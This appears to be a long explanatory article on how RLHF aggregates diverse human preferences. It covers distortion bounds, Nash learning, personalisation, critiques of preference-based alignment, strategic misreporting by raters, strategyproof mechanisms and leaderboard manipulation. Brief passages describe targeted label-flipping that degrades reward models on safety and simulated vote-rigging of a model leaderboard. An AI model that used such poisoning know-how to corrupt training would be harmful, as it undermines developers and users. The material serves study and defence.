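Standard reward learning does worse than this bound. If nothing limits how far training moves the model, the model ends up always giving the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, which is 5.5 at γ = 4.6. They also show that for large γ the distortion is at least about γ, twice the unavoidable minimum.

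Borda scores can miss the best response in ordinary data too. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used a survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning favoured each of the four answers. The answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. These utilities are inferred from how many people in each group gave each answer, so the example illustrates how the two methods can disagree but doesn't measure what anybody lost.

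### What the drift penalty changes

Gölz and colleagues prove that reward learning can have far higher distortion, growing exponentially in γ, when the usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

Suppose a company trains a small model on comparisons that mostly involve replies from a much better model. For 95 percent of users, the better model's reply C is worth 1, the small model's English reply A is worth 0.2, and its Portuguese reply B is worth 0. The other 5 percent read only Portuguese, so B is worth 1 to them, and A and C are worth 0. With γ at 4.6, A beats C 4.8 percent of the time and B beats C 5.9 percent of the time. Since nearly all the comparisons are against C, the reward model scores B above A.

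That would be harmless if the policy could learn to write C. But the small model almost never writes anything like it, and the penalty keeps the model from changing enough to do so. It can only choose between A and B, and it learns to answer everyone in Portuguese. Average utility is 0.05, when it could have been 0.19. In a direct comparison, A would have beaten B 68 percent of the time, but the dataset contains very few such comparisons.

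In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the compared responses and those the starting model writes. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The group analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to γ times the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's frequency in one source and its frequency in the other. Without a mismatch, reward learning is within a constant factor of the best possible method. Their paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

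The reply is convincing for a developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own outputs, but less so for one who reuses a public dataset built from other companies' models. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. They worry about this for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

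### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

The 23 voters in the previous section preferred A to B by one vote, B to C by three and C to A by seven, so whichever response is picked, a majority prefers another. A maximal lottery instead gives each response a probability, chosen so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. For a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 3/11 (27 percent), B gets 7/11 (64 percent) and C gets 1/11 (9 percent).

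Suppose a rival always answers C. The lottery answers A 27 percent of the time and loses by seven votes, and it answers B 64 percent of the time and wins by three. The losses and wins cancel on average because the lottery answers A and B in a ratio of three to seven. They also cancel against a rival that always answers A or B.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. The developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so it can represent a cycle that single scores can't. The policy then plays against versions of itself, and training moves it towards

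$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy whose responses do best against the strongest opponent. With one prompt and no penalty for drift, it is the maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the distortion bound that no method can beat, with or without the drift penalty. The argument is short:

1. People prefer the Nash policy's responses to any permitted rival's at least half the time. That includes the policy with the highest social welfare, even though nobody knows which one it is.

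2. For any person and any two responses *x* and *y*, the logistic curve satisfies *P*(*x* ≻ *y*) − ½ ≤ γ(*L* *u*(*x*) − ℓ *u*(*y*)). Here *L* is the curve's slope in the middle, which is ¼, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and γ, which is about 0.107 when γ is 4.6.

3. Averaging over people and responses turns the utilities into social welfare *W*, so 0 ≤ *L* *W*(Nash) − ℓ *W*(best). The best policy's welfare is therefore at most *L*/ℓ times that of the Nash policy, and *L*/ℓ is 2.34.

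Borda scores each response against the average alternative and never compares its winner directly with the best response. It therefore needs the second step twice, which is why its guarantee is 2.34 squared. In the Portuguese example, Nash learning would compare A with B, the only replies the model can give, and choose A.

The bound concerns the worst case, and Nash learning is no better for minorities. When one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always gives that response. It mixes responses only when majorities form a cycle. For the five raters in the previous section, it would give the blunt reply every time, although two of them ranked it last. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are.

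Random answers also have a drawback, since two people who ask the same question may get different answers. This hardly matters for a eulogy. On a contested political question it may even be an advantage because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, any fixed answer will leave out some considerations on one side. It would probably be a problem for a company that uses a chatbot to explain its refund policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that some of the work linking such methods to voting theory is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

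### Asking raters for more

One comparison per rater can't reveal strength of feeling, so a developer can ask for more. Suppose each rater judges the eulogy replies twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first answer. The two populations would then no longer look the same. In the first, 50.3 percent of raters would give the same answer both times, compared with 56.6 percent in the second, because the people who hate the joke are very consistent.

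But a third population would match the second on both figures. If half the people pick the joke 71.8 percent of the time and the other half pick it 36.4 percent of the time, the joke still wins 54.1 percent of comparisons, and people asked twice still give the same answer 56.6 percent of the time. The average score difference is +0.19, so the joke does good on average. Asking twice shows that people differ, but not whether the strongest feelings are for the joke or against it.

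Halpern and colleagues report stronger results when the developer can assume more about people's preferences, for example that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Then two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is. The developer could use this to optimise any formula for welfare, including ones that favour equality. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, so only a formula that accounts for the spread would choose between them. This approach depends on having the right features, which no number of comparisons guarantees.

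Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same rater to estimate how much people differ, then use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction brought the trained policy closer to the best one. But it uses only the size of the differences. At the strength their theory recommends, it would still favour the joke in the second population.

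They also show what a developer could learn by having one rater of every type judge every pair. If the raters choose independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for one response rather than the other are the product of the raters' individual odds, and multiplying the odds is equivalent to adding the raters' score differences. In a panel of ten that represents the second population, nine raters mildly like the joke and one hates it. The odds of a unanimous vote for the joke rather than the plain reply are 1.5⁹ × 1/99, or about 0.39. Unanimous panels therefore favour the plain reply, which is the correct choice, by about 2.6 to 1.

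However, only about one panel in 2,800 would agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any training loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy has to discard every panel that disagrees. A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but must then train and store all the models. The team tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length texts. The trained policy agreed with the true average utility in 71.7 percent of test cases, compared with 67.4 percent for the standard method. But the simulation kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which a developer paying human raters couldn't afford.

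Two other sources of information are easier to collect. A rater who picks the best of three responses judges it better than both of the others, which gives two comparisons at once, though the rater has to read a third response. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such choices reveal almost everything about the mix of preferences, again under structural conditions. Response times can be recorded without extra work from the rater, and people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. But raters also decide faster when the texts are short, or when pay by the task leads them to skim.

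### More than one winner

One alternative to maximising average utility is to train for the worst-off group. This method estimates each group's utility for every response and chooses the response whose lowest group score is highest. It protects a minority that maximising the average would sacrifice, but it requires comparing utility levels between groups, and preference comparisons don't contain that information.

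Suppose a reply X is worth 5 to one group and 1 to another, and Y is worth 2 to both. A rule that picks the reply with the highest minimum score chooses Y. Adding 10 to all of the second group's scores doesn't change any comparisons, because they depend only on differences between a group's scores. But the lowest scores are now 5 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule chooses X. Shirali and colleagues prove that weighted averages are essentially the only formulas that avoid this problem when they combine people's scores one response at a time. A developer can fix the zero point by convention, for example by giving every group a score of 0 for the starting model's answer, but that choice is a judgment about what each group is owed and can't be derived from the data.

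Developers can also train several reward models, usually by grouping raters by demographics or similar choices and fitting one model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages, without grouping the raters first. The system can then show users several answers, draw one at random, write a statement that combines them, or pick the model that suits each user.

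The methods that go furthest personalise the model to each user. One person doesn't provide enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, so these methods describe each user with a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward models, and estimate them from a handful of choices. In the bread example, a chatbot that has information about who can't eat gluten achieves an average utility of 0.268, compared with 0.187 for the best single recipe.

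In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) combine this idea with Nash learning. Their method gives each group its own lottery and mixes the lotteries for users who belong to several groups. They prove that it reaches Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, still with one comparison per person. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1 percent of users, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if the group made up 10 percent.

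They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees from a public tasting. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training, and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | 1.08 |
| Serving a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

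Nash learning raised average welfare across all the tasters but lowered it for several groups, so serving coffee at random did better by this measure. The six groups included people with children, people who work from home and coffee experts. The team chose them by judgment after looking at part of the data, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen without seeing the data.

Separate answers have drawbacks that a welfare calculation misses. Halpern and colleagues mention that a personalised model may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared standard of truth or safety sometimes matters more than suiting each user. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to a group looking for a restaurant. Splitting up lets everyone eat what they like, but it may divide people unnecessarily, and sometimes it isn't possible. A national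 government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Every method so far treats raters' choices as evidence of what people want and looks for a good way to add them up. Conitzer and colleagues think developers should do this more openly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

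1. The people an AI system affects will disagree about how it should behave.
2. Training turns their feedback into one pattern of behaviour, so it combines their views whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so.
3. Reasonable rules give different results, as the 23 voters show.
4. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has worked out what many of these rules do and how they fail.
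5. Developers should therefore choose a rule deliberately, with the help of that theory.

Proponents of combining preferences from a varied group expect the result to be fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions, since such a group is less likely to miss something. In one proposal, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the developer fits a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its ratings by an explicit formula.

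The first four premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion gives developers less guidance than it seems to. A developer can learn from theory that Borda is sensitive to near-duplicates and that maximal lotteries ignore outvoted minorities, but not which of these is worse. Conitzer and colleagues leave some of the hardest choices open, such as whether experienced raters should count for more. They also ask whether developers should correct raters' psychological biases, since a company could use such "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback. Juries are also expensive, because several people have to rank what one person ranks today.

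Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the target itself. They start from the best-known argument for adding up preferences, the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that utility functions can represent each person's preferences and the AI system's, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. If people also share beliefs about the facts, the system must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who might turn out to be anyone. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a version of the theorem to defend the average as the goal of training, and describes the theorem's axioms as widely accepted.

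Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions about utility. Someone deciding between a career and a family may be unable to rank them, and then no utility function describes her preferences. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss also needs a moral argument, which utility theory doesn't supply. A defender of averaging can answer that the theorem describes an ideal, and that nobody needs complete preferences about everything to say which of two eulogies is better. This reply seems right for narrow questions of taste, but much weaker for a general assistant that people consult about their careers.

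Their other argument concerns what raters actually report:

1. Raters usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They don't say what they would want for themselves.
2. A majority can apply a standard badly. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, most will call a response that contains one harmless.
3. Adding up such judgments therefore needn't measure either welfare or harm.
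4. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and are only evidence of them.
5. Developers should therefore align a system with standards suited to its role, and the people it affects should agree on those standards.

For a general chatbot, the standard would be a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which of two hard choices is better and who refuses to harm others. In the team's example, users are asked whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most might say yes. Counting their answers settles what users would enjoy, but not whether to build the model, because the copyright holders have a claim that more votes can't override, and perhaps a veto. For judgments of harm, the team suggests giving more weight to the people most at risk, partly because they often know more about it.

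*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses this criticism and adds that the training signal stays fixed after the developer collects it, while users and the world keep changing. Written standards can also go out of date, but a company can revise a document more cheaply than it can collect new comparisons.

People also disagree about standards, so somebody has to combine their views on those instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society must decide collectively what a good assistant is, but they want it to do so through bargaining and agreement rather than by adding up votes. Each party could reject terms it has good reason to refuse. But the system still has to do something when the parties can't agree, and whoever chooses that fallback is choosing a rule for settling their disagreement.

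The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Conitzer and colleagues don't limit voting to personal preferences, and suggest that ethical principles could be the "voters", with raters judging how well each response satisfies each principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want to stop collecting comparisons. They see existing RLHF as a way to teach a model standards such as harmlessness, and think developers are wrong to call it alignment with people's preferences.

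The disagreement matters most when a minority objects. If comparisons measure what people like and 10 percent of raters reject a response, its score should fall in proportion to how strongly they feel. If comparisons measure whether a response is harmful, those 10 percent may be the only raters who noticed the harm, and the developer should find out why they objected before counting votes. For either approach, the dataset would have to record more than the winner and loser of each comparison. At a minimum, it would also need to include what question the raters were answering and which judgments came from the same person.

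## Raters who misreport to steer the model

The five raters who judged replies to a short story all answered honestly, and training favoured B, the tactful criticism. Three of them preferred A, the blunt reply. Suppose one of these three works out that B leads only because every rater ranks it above C, the empty praise, so he falsely reports that he prefers C to B. This is strategic misreporting, in which a rater knowingly reports a false preference because he expects to like the resulting model better.

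Since training with the Bradley–Terry loss orders responses by Borda score, the effect of such lies is easy to calculate.

| Supporters of A who falsely rank C above B | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

One false ranking produces a tie, and two put A first. With β at 5, two false rankings raise A's share of the optimal policy's responses from 18 to 76 percent and cut B's from 82 to 19 percent. Neither false ranking involves A, so a developer who checked every comparison involving A would find nothing wrong.

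The lie can also backfire. B's two supporters already rank A last, so they can't lower its score any further. But they prefer C to A, so they may rank C first if they expect A to win. If they do this while all three of A's supporters rank C above B, C scores 0.7, A 0.6 and B 0.2. The model then learns to give empty praise, which all five raters consider worse than B.

A strategic rater misreports his preferences to make the model good by his own standards. He differs from a careless rater, who doesn't mind what the model learns, and from a saboteur, who wants it to be bad. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers may have been a saboteur. Manyika and colleagues treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a rater's strategy. The usual checks on effort don't catch a strategic rater, because he reads both responses closely, gets the golden questions right and gives the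 same answer when asked again. Peer prediction would cost a lone liar money but could reward a group that told the same lie.

A few deliberately false labels can also do more damage than the same number of careless ones. In *SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models score safety, flipping between 0.5 and 5 percent of the preference labels at random changed a reward model very little. Flipping targeted labels at the same rates made it much less accurate on safety, while its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed.

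It isn't always clear what counts as a lie. The man who clicked the one-sided answer about rent control does want a one-sided model. His click is false only because the company asked him which response was better. The theory in this area mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that raters value a model by how much they like its responses.

### One rater who exaggerates

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether any training method can make honesty the best choice for raters. In their model, *k* raters each judge *n* pairs of responses that the developer has chosen in advance. Each rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features. The developer knows the features but has to estimate the weights from the rater's choices. Rater *i* values a policy π at *J*ᵢ(π), the average score that rater would give its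 responses.

A training method is strategyproof if every rater does at least as well by reporting honestly as by reporting anything else, whatever data the other raters supply:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i})\big)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\pi(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big)\right]$$

Here *D*ᵢ* is the data rater *i* produces with his true weights, *D̃*ᵢ is the data he produces with some false weights, and *D*₋ᵢ is everyone else's data. The formula averages over the randomness in people's clicks. The condition is demanding because honesty has to be best even when the others are lying. It also covers only one kind of lie, in which the rater consistently acts like someone with different tastes. The team left out raters who change individual clicks afterwards because it didn't want to count a rater as dishonest for correcting his own slips.

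The team shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. In one example, response X scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for politeness, while Y scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for politeness. The first rater values only detail and the second only politeness. X's total value to them is 1 and Y's is 0.75, so a method that maximises welfare picks X. But if the first rater claims to dislike politeness as much as he likes detail, X's reported total falls to 0.5, below Y's 0.75, and the method picks Y, which he prefers. Raters can also manipulate a method that trains for the worst-off rater by pretending to be that rater.

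A single dishonest rater can do much more damage than this. The method in the team's main example fits a separate reward model to each rater and maximises a cautious estimate of their average. Suppose a simplified version has ten raters. Nine care only about accuracy, and an accurate reply is worth 0.1 to each of them. The tenth likes replies that mention his employer. The model can give either an accurate reply or a wrong one that uses British spelling throughout and mentions his employer so briefly that it is worth only 0.01 to him. None of the raters cares about the spelling. If they all report honestly, the accurate reply totals 0.9 and the wrong one 0.01.

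If the tenth rater claims that British spelling is worth 1 to him, the wrong reply wins by 1 to 0.9, and the model learns a reply with a true total value of 0.01. The example still works if that value is closer to zero. He exaggerates about British spelling because the reply has plenty of it and no other rater's report on it offsets his. Claiming to love mentions of his employer would have worked less well, because the reply contains so few of them.

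Raters can't type in such numbers, but they can click as if they felt strongly. Suppose nine raters each pick the accurate reply 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their score differences add up to 3.65 in its favor. The tenth rater is almost indifferent but rejects the accurate reply 99 times in 100, which gives a difference of 4.6 the other way and outweighs the other nine. Standard training pools everyone's clicks, so his lie would only reduce the accurate reply's share from 59 to 54 percent, and that reply would still win. A developer who instead adds up raters' score differences to account for strength of feeling gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

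### What strategyproofness costs

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship. Under every other such rule, some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

Replacing Borda with another rule doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with 23 voters, instant runoff elects A. Nine of those voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them put C first instead, B has the fewest first places and drops out, its votes go to C, and C beats A by 15 to 8. By lying about their favourite, the two voters get their second choice instead of their last.

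Having raters compare only two responses at a time does not necessarily avoid the theorem. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options, but reward learning also uses each comparison to score other responses, so a false report about B and C could help A.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to calculate what strategyproofness costs. Their proof turns an election into a training problem:

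1. Each candidate becomes a response with a feature of its own, so raters can rank the responses in any order. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing.

2. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either always follow one rater or only ever choose between two fixed responses.

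3. If it follows one rater, suppose that everyone else puts her favourite last, and that her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method achieves a total value of about 1, when it could have achieved nearly *k*.

4. If it only chooses between two fixed responses, suppose that both are almost worthless to everyone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters. With ten raters, it may achieve only a tenth of the possible welfare. The loss would be much smaller where raters mostly agree, since following any one rater's preferences would then suit the others too.

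If the method always gives the same response to a prompt, the original theorem is enough for the second step. Such a method must be a dictatorship or allow at most two responses to win. But language models choose their responses partly at random, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. For this case the team uses a later result by Gibbard. As the team states it, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed options.

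That is narrower than what Gibbard proved, because his theorem also allows any strategyproof rule that depends on a single voter's report. For example, a developer could draw a rater at random and toss a coin between her two favourite responses. She can't gain by lying, because naming any other pair would make the coin toss worse for her. The team's proof doesn't rule this method out. In its example, each rater has a favourite of her own and they all share a second choice. The coin picks the shared response half the time, so the method achieves about half the possible welfare, which is far more than 1/*k*.

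Flipping a coin between a rater's top two responses does not reliably close the gap. If each rater has two private favourites ahead of the shared response, the coin never picks the shared one, and welfare falls back to 1/*k* of the best. Longer lists of private favourites do the same to methods that draw from a rater's top three or top ten. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a complete account of strategyproof methods as a long-standing open problem for people who compare lotteries by expected value, even when there are only finitely many alternatives.

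With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible total value, but a simple one guarantees that much. The developer picks one rater at random and gives everyone her favourite response. She values it at least as much as the response that is best for the whole group. If no response has a negative value for anyone, the total averaged over all possible picks is therefore at least 1/*k* of the highest possible total.

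Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof methods as giving each rater a menu of possible models, set entirely by the other raters' reports, and using her own report only to pick her favourite from it. Drawing a rater at random satisfies this condition, as does a separate majority vote on each question the model will face.

They also find that ordinary RLHF amounts to drawing a rater at random in one limiting case, which requires three conditions. Raters must always click the response they prefer, so that a lie can reverse a preference but can't exaggerate it. Each rater must supply the same share of the labels on every kind of question. The model must choose between two responses with the fitted probabilities. The two liars in the short-story example gained because training went beyond matching those probabilities and pushed the model towards the highest-scoring response.

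### A median instead of an average

A developer can do better than 1/*k* by assuming more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's clicks most probable. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out all the weights that are also reasonably consistent with the clicks.
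3. Choose one candidate set of weights for each rater and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of candidates.
4. Value each policy by the median weights that make it look worst. This is the pessimistic part, which stops training from relying on uncertain estimates.
5. Choose the policy with the highest value.

Using the median limits what a rater can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose five raters' weights on detail are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The average and the median are both 0.3. If the last rater reports 9 instead of 0.9, the average rises to 1.92 but the median stays at 0.3. He can change the median only by reporting a weight below 0.3, which would lower it when he wants it higher. The rater who prefers British spelling would fail too, because the other nine raters put a weight of zero on spelling, so the median is zero.

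The algorithm avoids the impossibility result by relying on the assumption that the developer can make the model raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then raises every feature with a positive median weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Each feature is decided by a separate vote between two options, so raters gain nothing by lying.

Real features often conflict. Suppose the model can give either a detailed reply or a polite one, but not a reply that is both.

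| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on politeness | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | Detailed |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.9 | Polite |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | Polite |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 | Polite |

If the first rater reports weights of 1 and 0, the medians become 0.8 and 0.7, and he gets the detailed reply against the wishes of the other two.

Even under the team's assumptions, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Estimates contain errors, and an error near zero can change the sign of a median, so a rater may gain a little by lying. With high probability, his gain is at most

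$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *C* is a constant, *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage term κᵢ is small when the rater's comparisons reveal a lot about every policy that training might produce. Guarantees for honest raters usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a liar could steer training towards any of them. The rater can't change κᵢ himself, because it depends only on which pairs the developer shows him. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on his gain.

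The loss of welfare has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), apart from a logarithm and a coverage term, where *k* is the number of raters, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. A developer who doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part the same. With InstructGPT's 40 contractors and the 4,096 features of a LLaMA 7B reward model, bringing *k*√(*d*/*n*) down to 0.1 would take about 655 million comparisons per rater. This is a worst-case formula, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice, but the guarantee is useful only when there are few features and each rater makes a very large number of comparisons.

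The median also ignores strong feelings, whether they are real or faked. Suppose nine raters in ten slightly dislike allergy warnings in recipes, with a weight of −0.05, and the tenth needs them, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.055, so the warnings increase welfare, but the median is −0.05, so the algorithm removes them. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this. The team's proof that the algorithm approaches the best policy relies on the median approaching the average, which it doesn't do when preferences are as lopsided as these.

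### Charging raters for their influence

Another way to discourage lies is to charge groups for influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study several groups that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A group that sees some value in every response but prefers some to others can gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues show that without payments, a group can always gain by lying in some way under a wide range of training rules.

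Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with ten raters, the nine who want accuracy would have received a total value of 0.9 without the tenth rater's report. If he makes the wrong reply win, they get nothing, so he owes 0.9 for a reply worth 0.01 to him. He does better by telling the truth and paying nothing. If the wrong reply really were worth 1 to him, he would still gain 0.1 after paying, and choosing that reply would produce the highest total value.

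Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply a similar idea to more detailed reports. Each rater divides 100 percent among the possible answers instead of picking one, and wants the combined result to be close to her own view. Suppose the developer takes a simple average, four raters put 50 percent on an answer, and a fifth thinks it deserves 60. The fifth rater does best by reporting 100, which brings the average to 60. The paper's procedure imposes a cost on each report, designed so that raters do best by reporting honestly.

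A provider could collect these charges by adjusting the bills of the customers Sun and colleagues have in mind, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city, who already split the cost of training. Hired raters, however, expect to receive money, and some earn little more than the minimum wage. A company could raise everyone's pay and then subtract the charges, but a rater might lose a day's wages because her honest opinion changed the outcome. Users who rate a free chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down have no bill to adjust. Cai and Li note that research on such mechanisms typically assumes that the raters are contracted professionals.

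Payment schemes also measure welfare in money. A lobby group that values the wrong reply at more than 0.9 can pay the charge and win, and under the scheme this is the best overall result. That may be acceptable when hospitals share a model, but it would be hard to defend for a chatbot's answers about rent control.

### Trusting accurate raters more

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments partly because billing is complicated. They change how much each rater counts over time. In each round, a rater states the chance that the first response is better. The developer later learns which response really was better, records 1 for the first or 0 for the second, and updates the rater's weight:

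$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left(1 - \alpha\,(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\right)$$

The number α sets how fast weights change. With several prompts in a round, the formula uses the average squared error. Suppose a rater believes the chance is 70 percent. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21, and if she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.3. With α at 0.1, after 100 rounds like this she has about 2.5 times as much weight on average if she reports honestly than if she exaggerates. Hao and Duan prove that raters who want as much weight as possible report honestly. Over many rounds, the combined judgment also becomes nearly as accurate as the best rater's, which doesn't happen when every rater keeps the same weight.

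The method works only if the developer eventually learns the right answer. The extended version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), limits it to questions such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can later answer. It states that generic crowdsourced tasks can't be verified this way. Sensors can't determine which of two eulogies is better, and a developer who used majority opinion instead would teach raters to predict the majority.

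Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic that raters care about how the final model behaves than about how much weight their ratings carry. A rater with strong views on rent control could answer traffic questions honestly for months to build up weight, then use it to steer the model on rent control.

Raters' motives also explain why the two teams disagree about the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on it, but Hao and Duan prove that it does not produce honest reports in their setting. A rater who wants the result to be close to his own view can't bring the median closer by exaggerating. But if he wants the system to select his report, he has a reason to guess the median and report that instead.

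### Do people do this?

Journalists have found contractors who cut corners, but there seems to be no direct evidence of hired raters lying to change a chatbot's opinions. Such lies would be hard to detect because they would look like ordinary minority preferences. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave false answers to screening questions. Those workers wanted access to better-paid tasks, so the studies show that they were willing to lie for money, but not that they wanted to influence a model.

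In the best experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player the team had built. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. In a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Participants who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time.

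People also behaved differently depending on whether they expected recommendations, which suggests that they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence the recommendations they get on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too many similar ones.

Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily dishonest, since the listeners may have been expressing their real tastes more clearly. Ignoring a song one enjoys is closer to strategic misreporting. But these listeners expected to get all the benefit of their feedback, while a rater who improves a shared model by his own standards gets only a small part of it. The experiment shows that ordinary people adapt their feedback to what they believe about an algorithm, but not that they would do so for a model they may never use.

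Elections offer some evidence about Borda's rule itself. Kiribati uses it for some elections, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that documents effective strategic voting there. Nauru uses a variant that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Voters there use the same tactics, but they seem to work much less well.

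Fleisig and colleagues mainly study public leaderboards that also use the Bradley–Terry model, in this case to rank language models. A high rank can bring a company users and funding, so the company has a stronger motive to cheat than a single rater does. They simulated manipulation on a public dataset from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with more than 100,000 votes on 55 models.

| Simulated manipulation | Largest rise in the ranking |
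|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 insincere votes | 20 places |
| Up to ten added copies of another model | 15 places |
| Up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suit the favoured model | 15 places |
| Added copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

Insincere votes could raise 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. Raising a model by two or three places often took less than 2 percent of the votes. As in the short-story example, votes on pairs that didn't include the favoured model could still help it by changing its rivals' scores.

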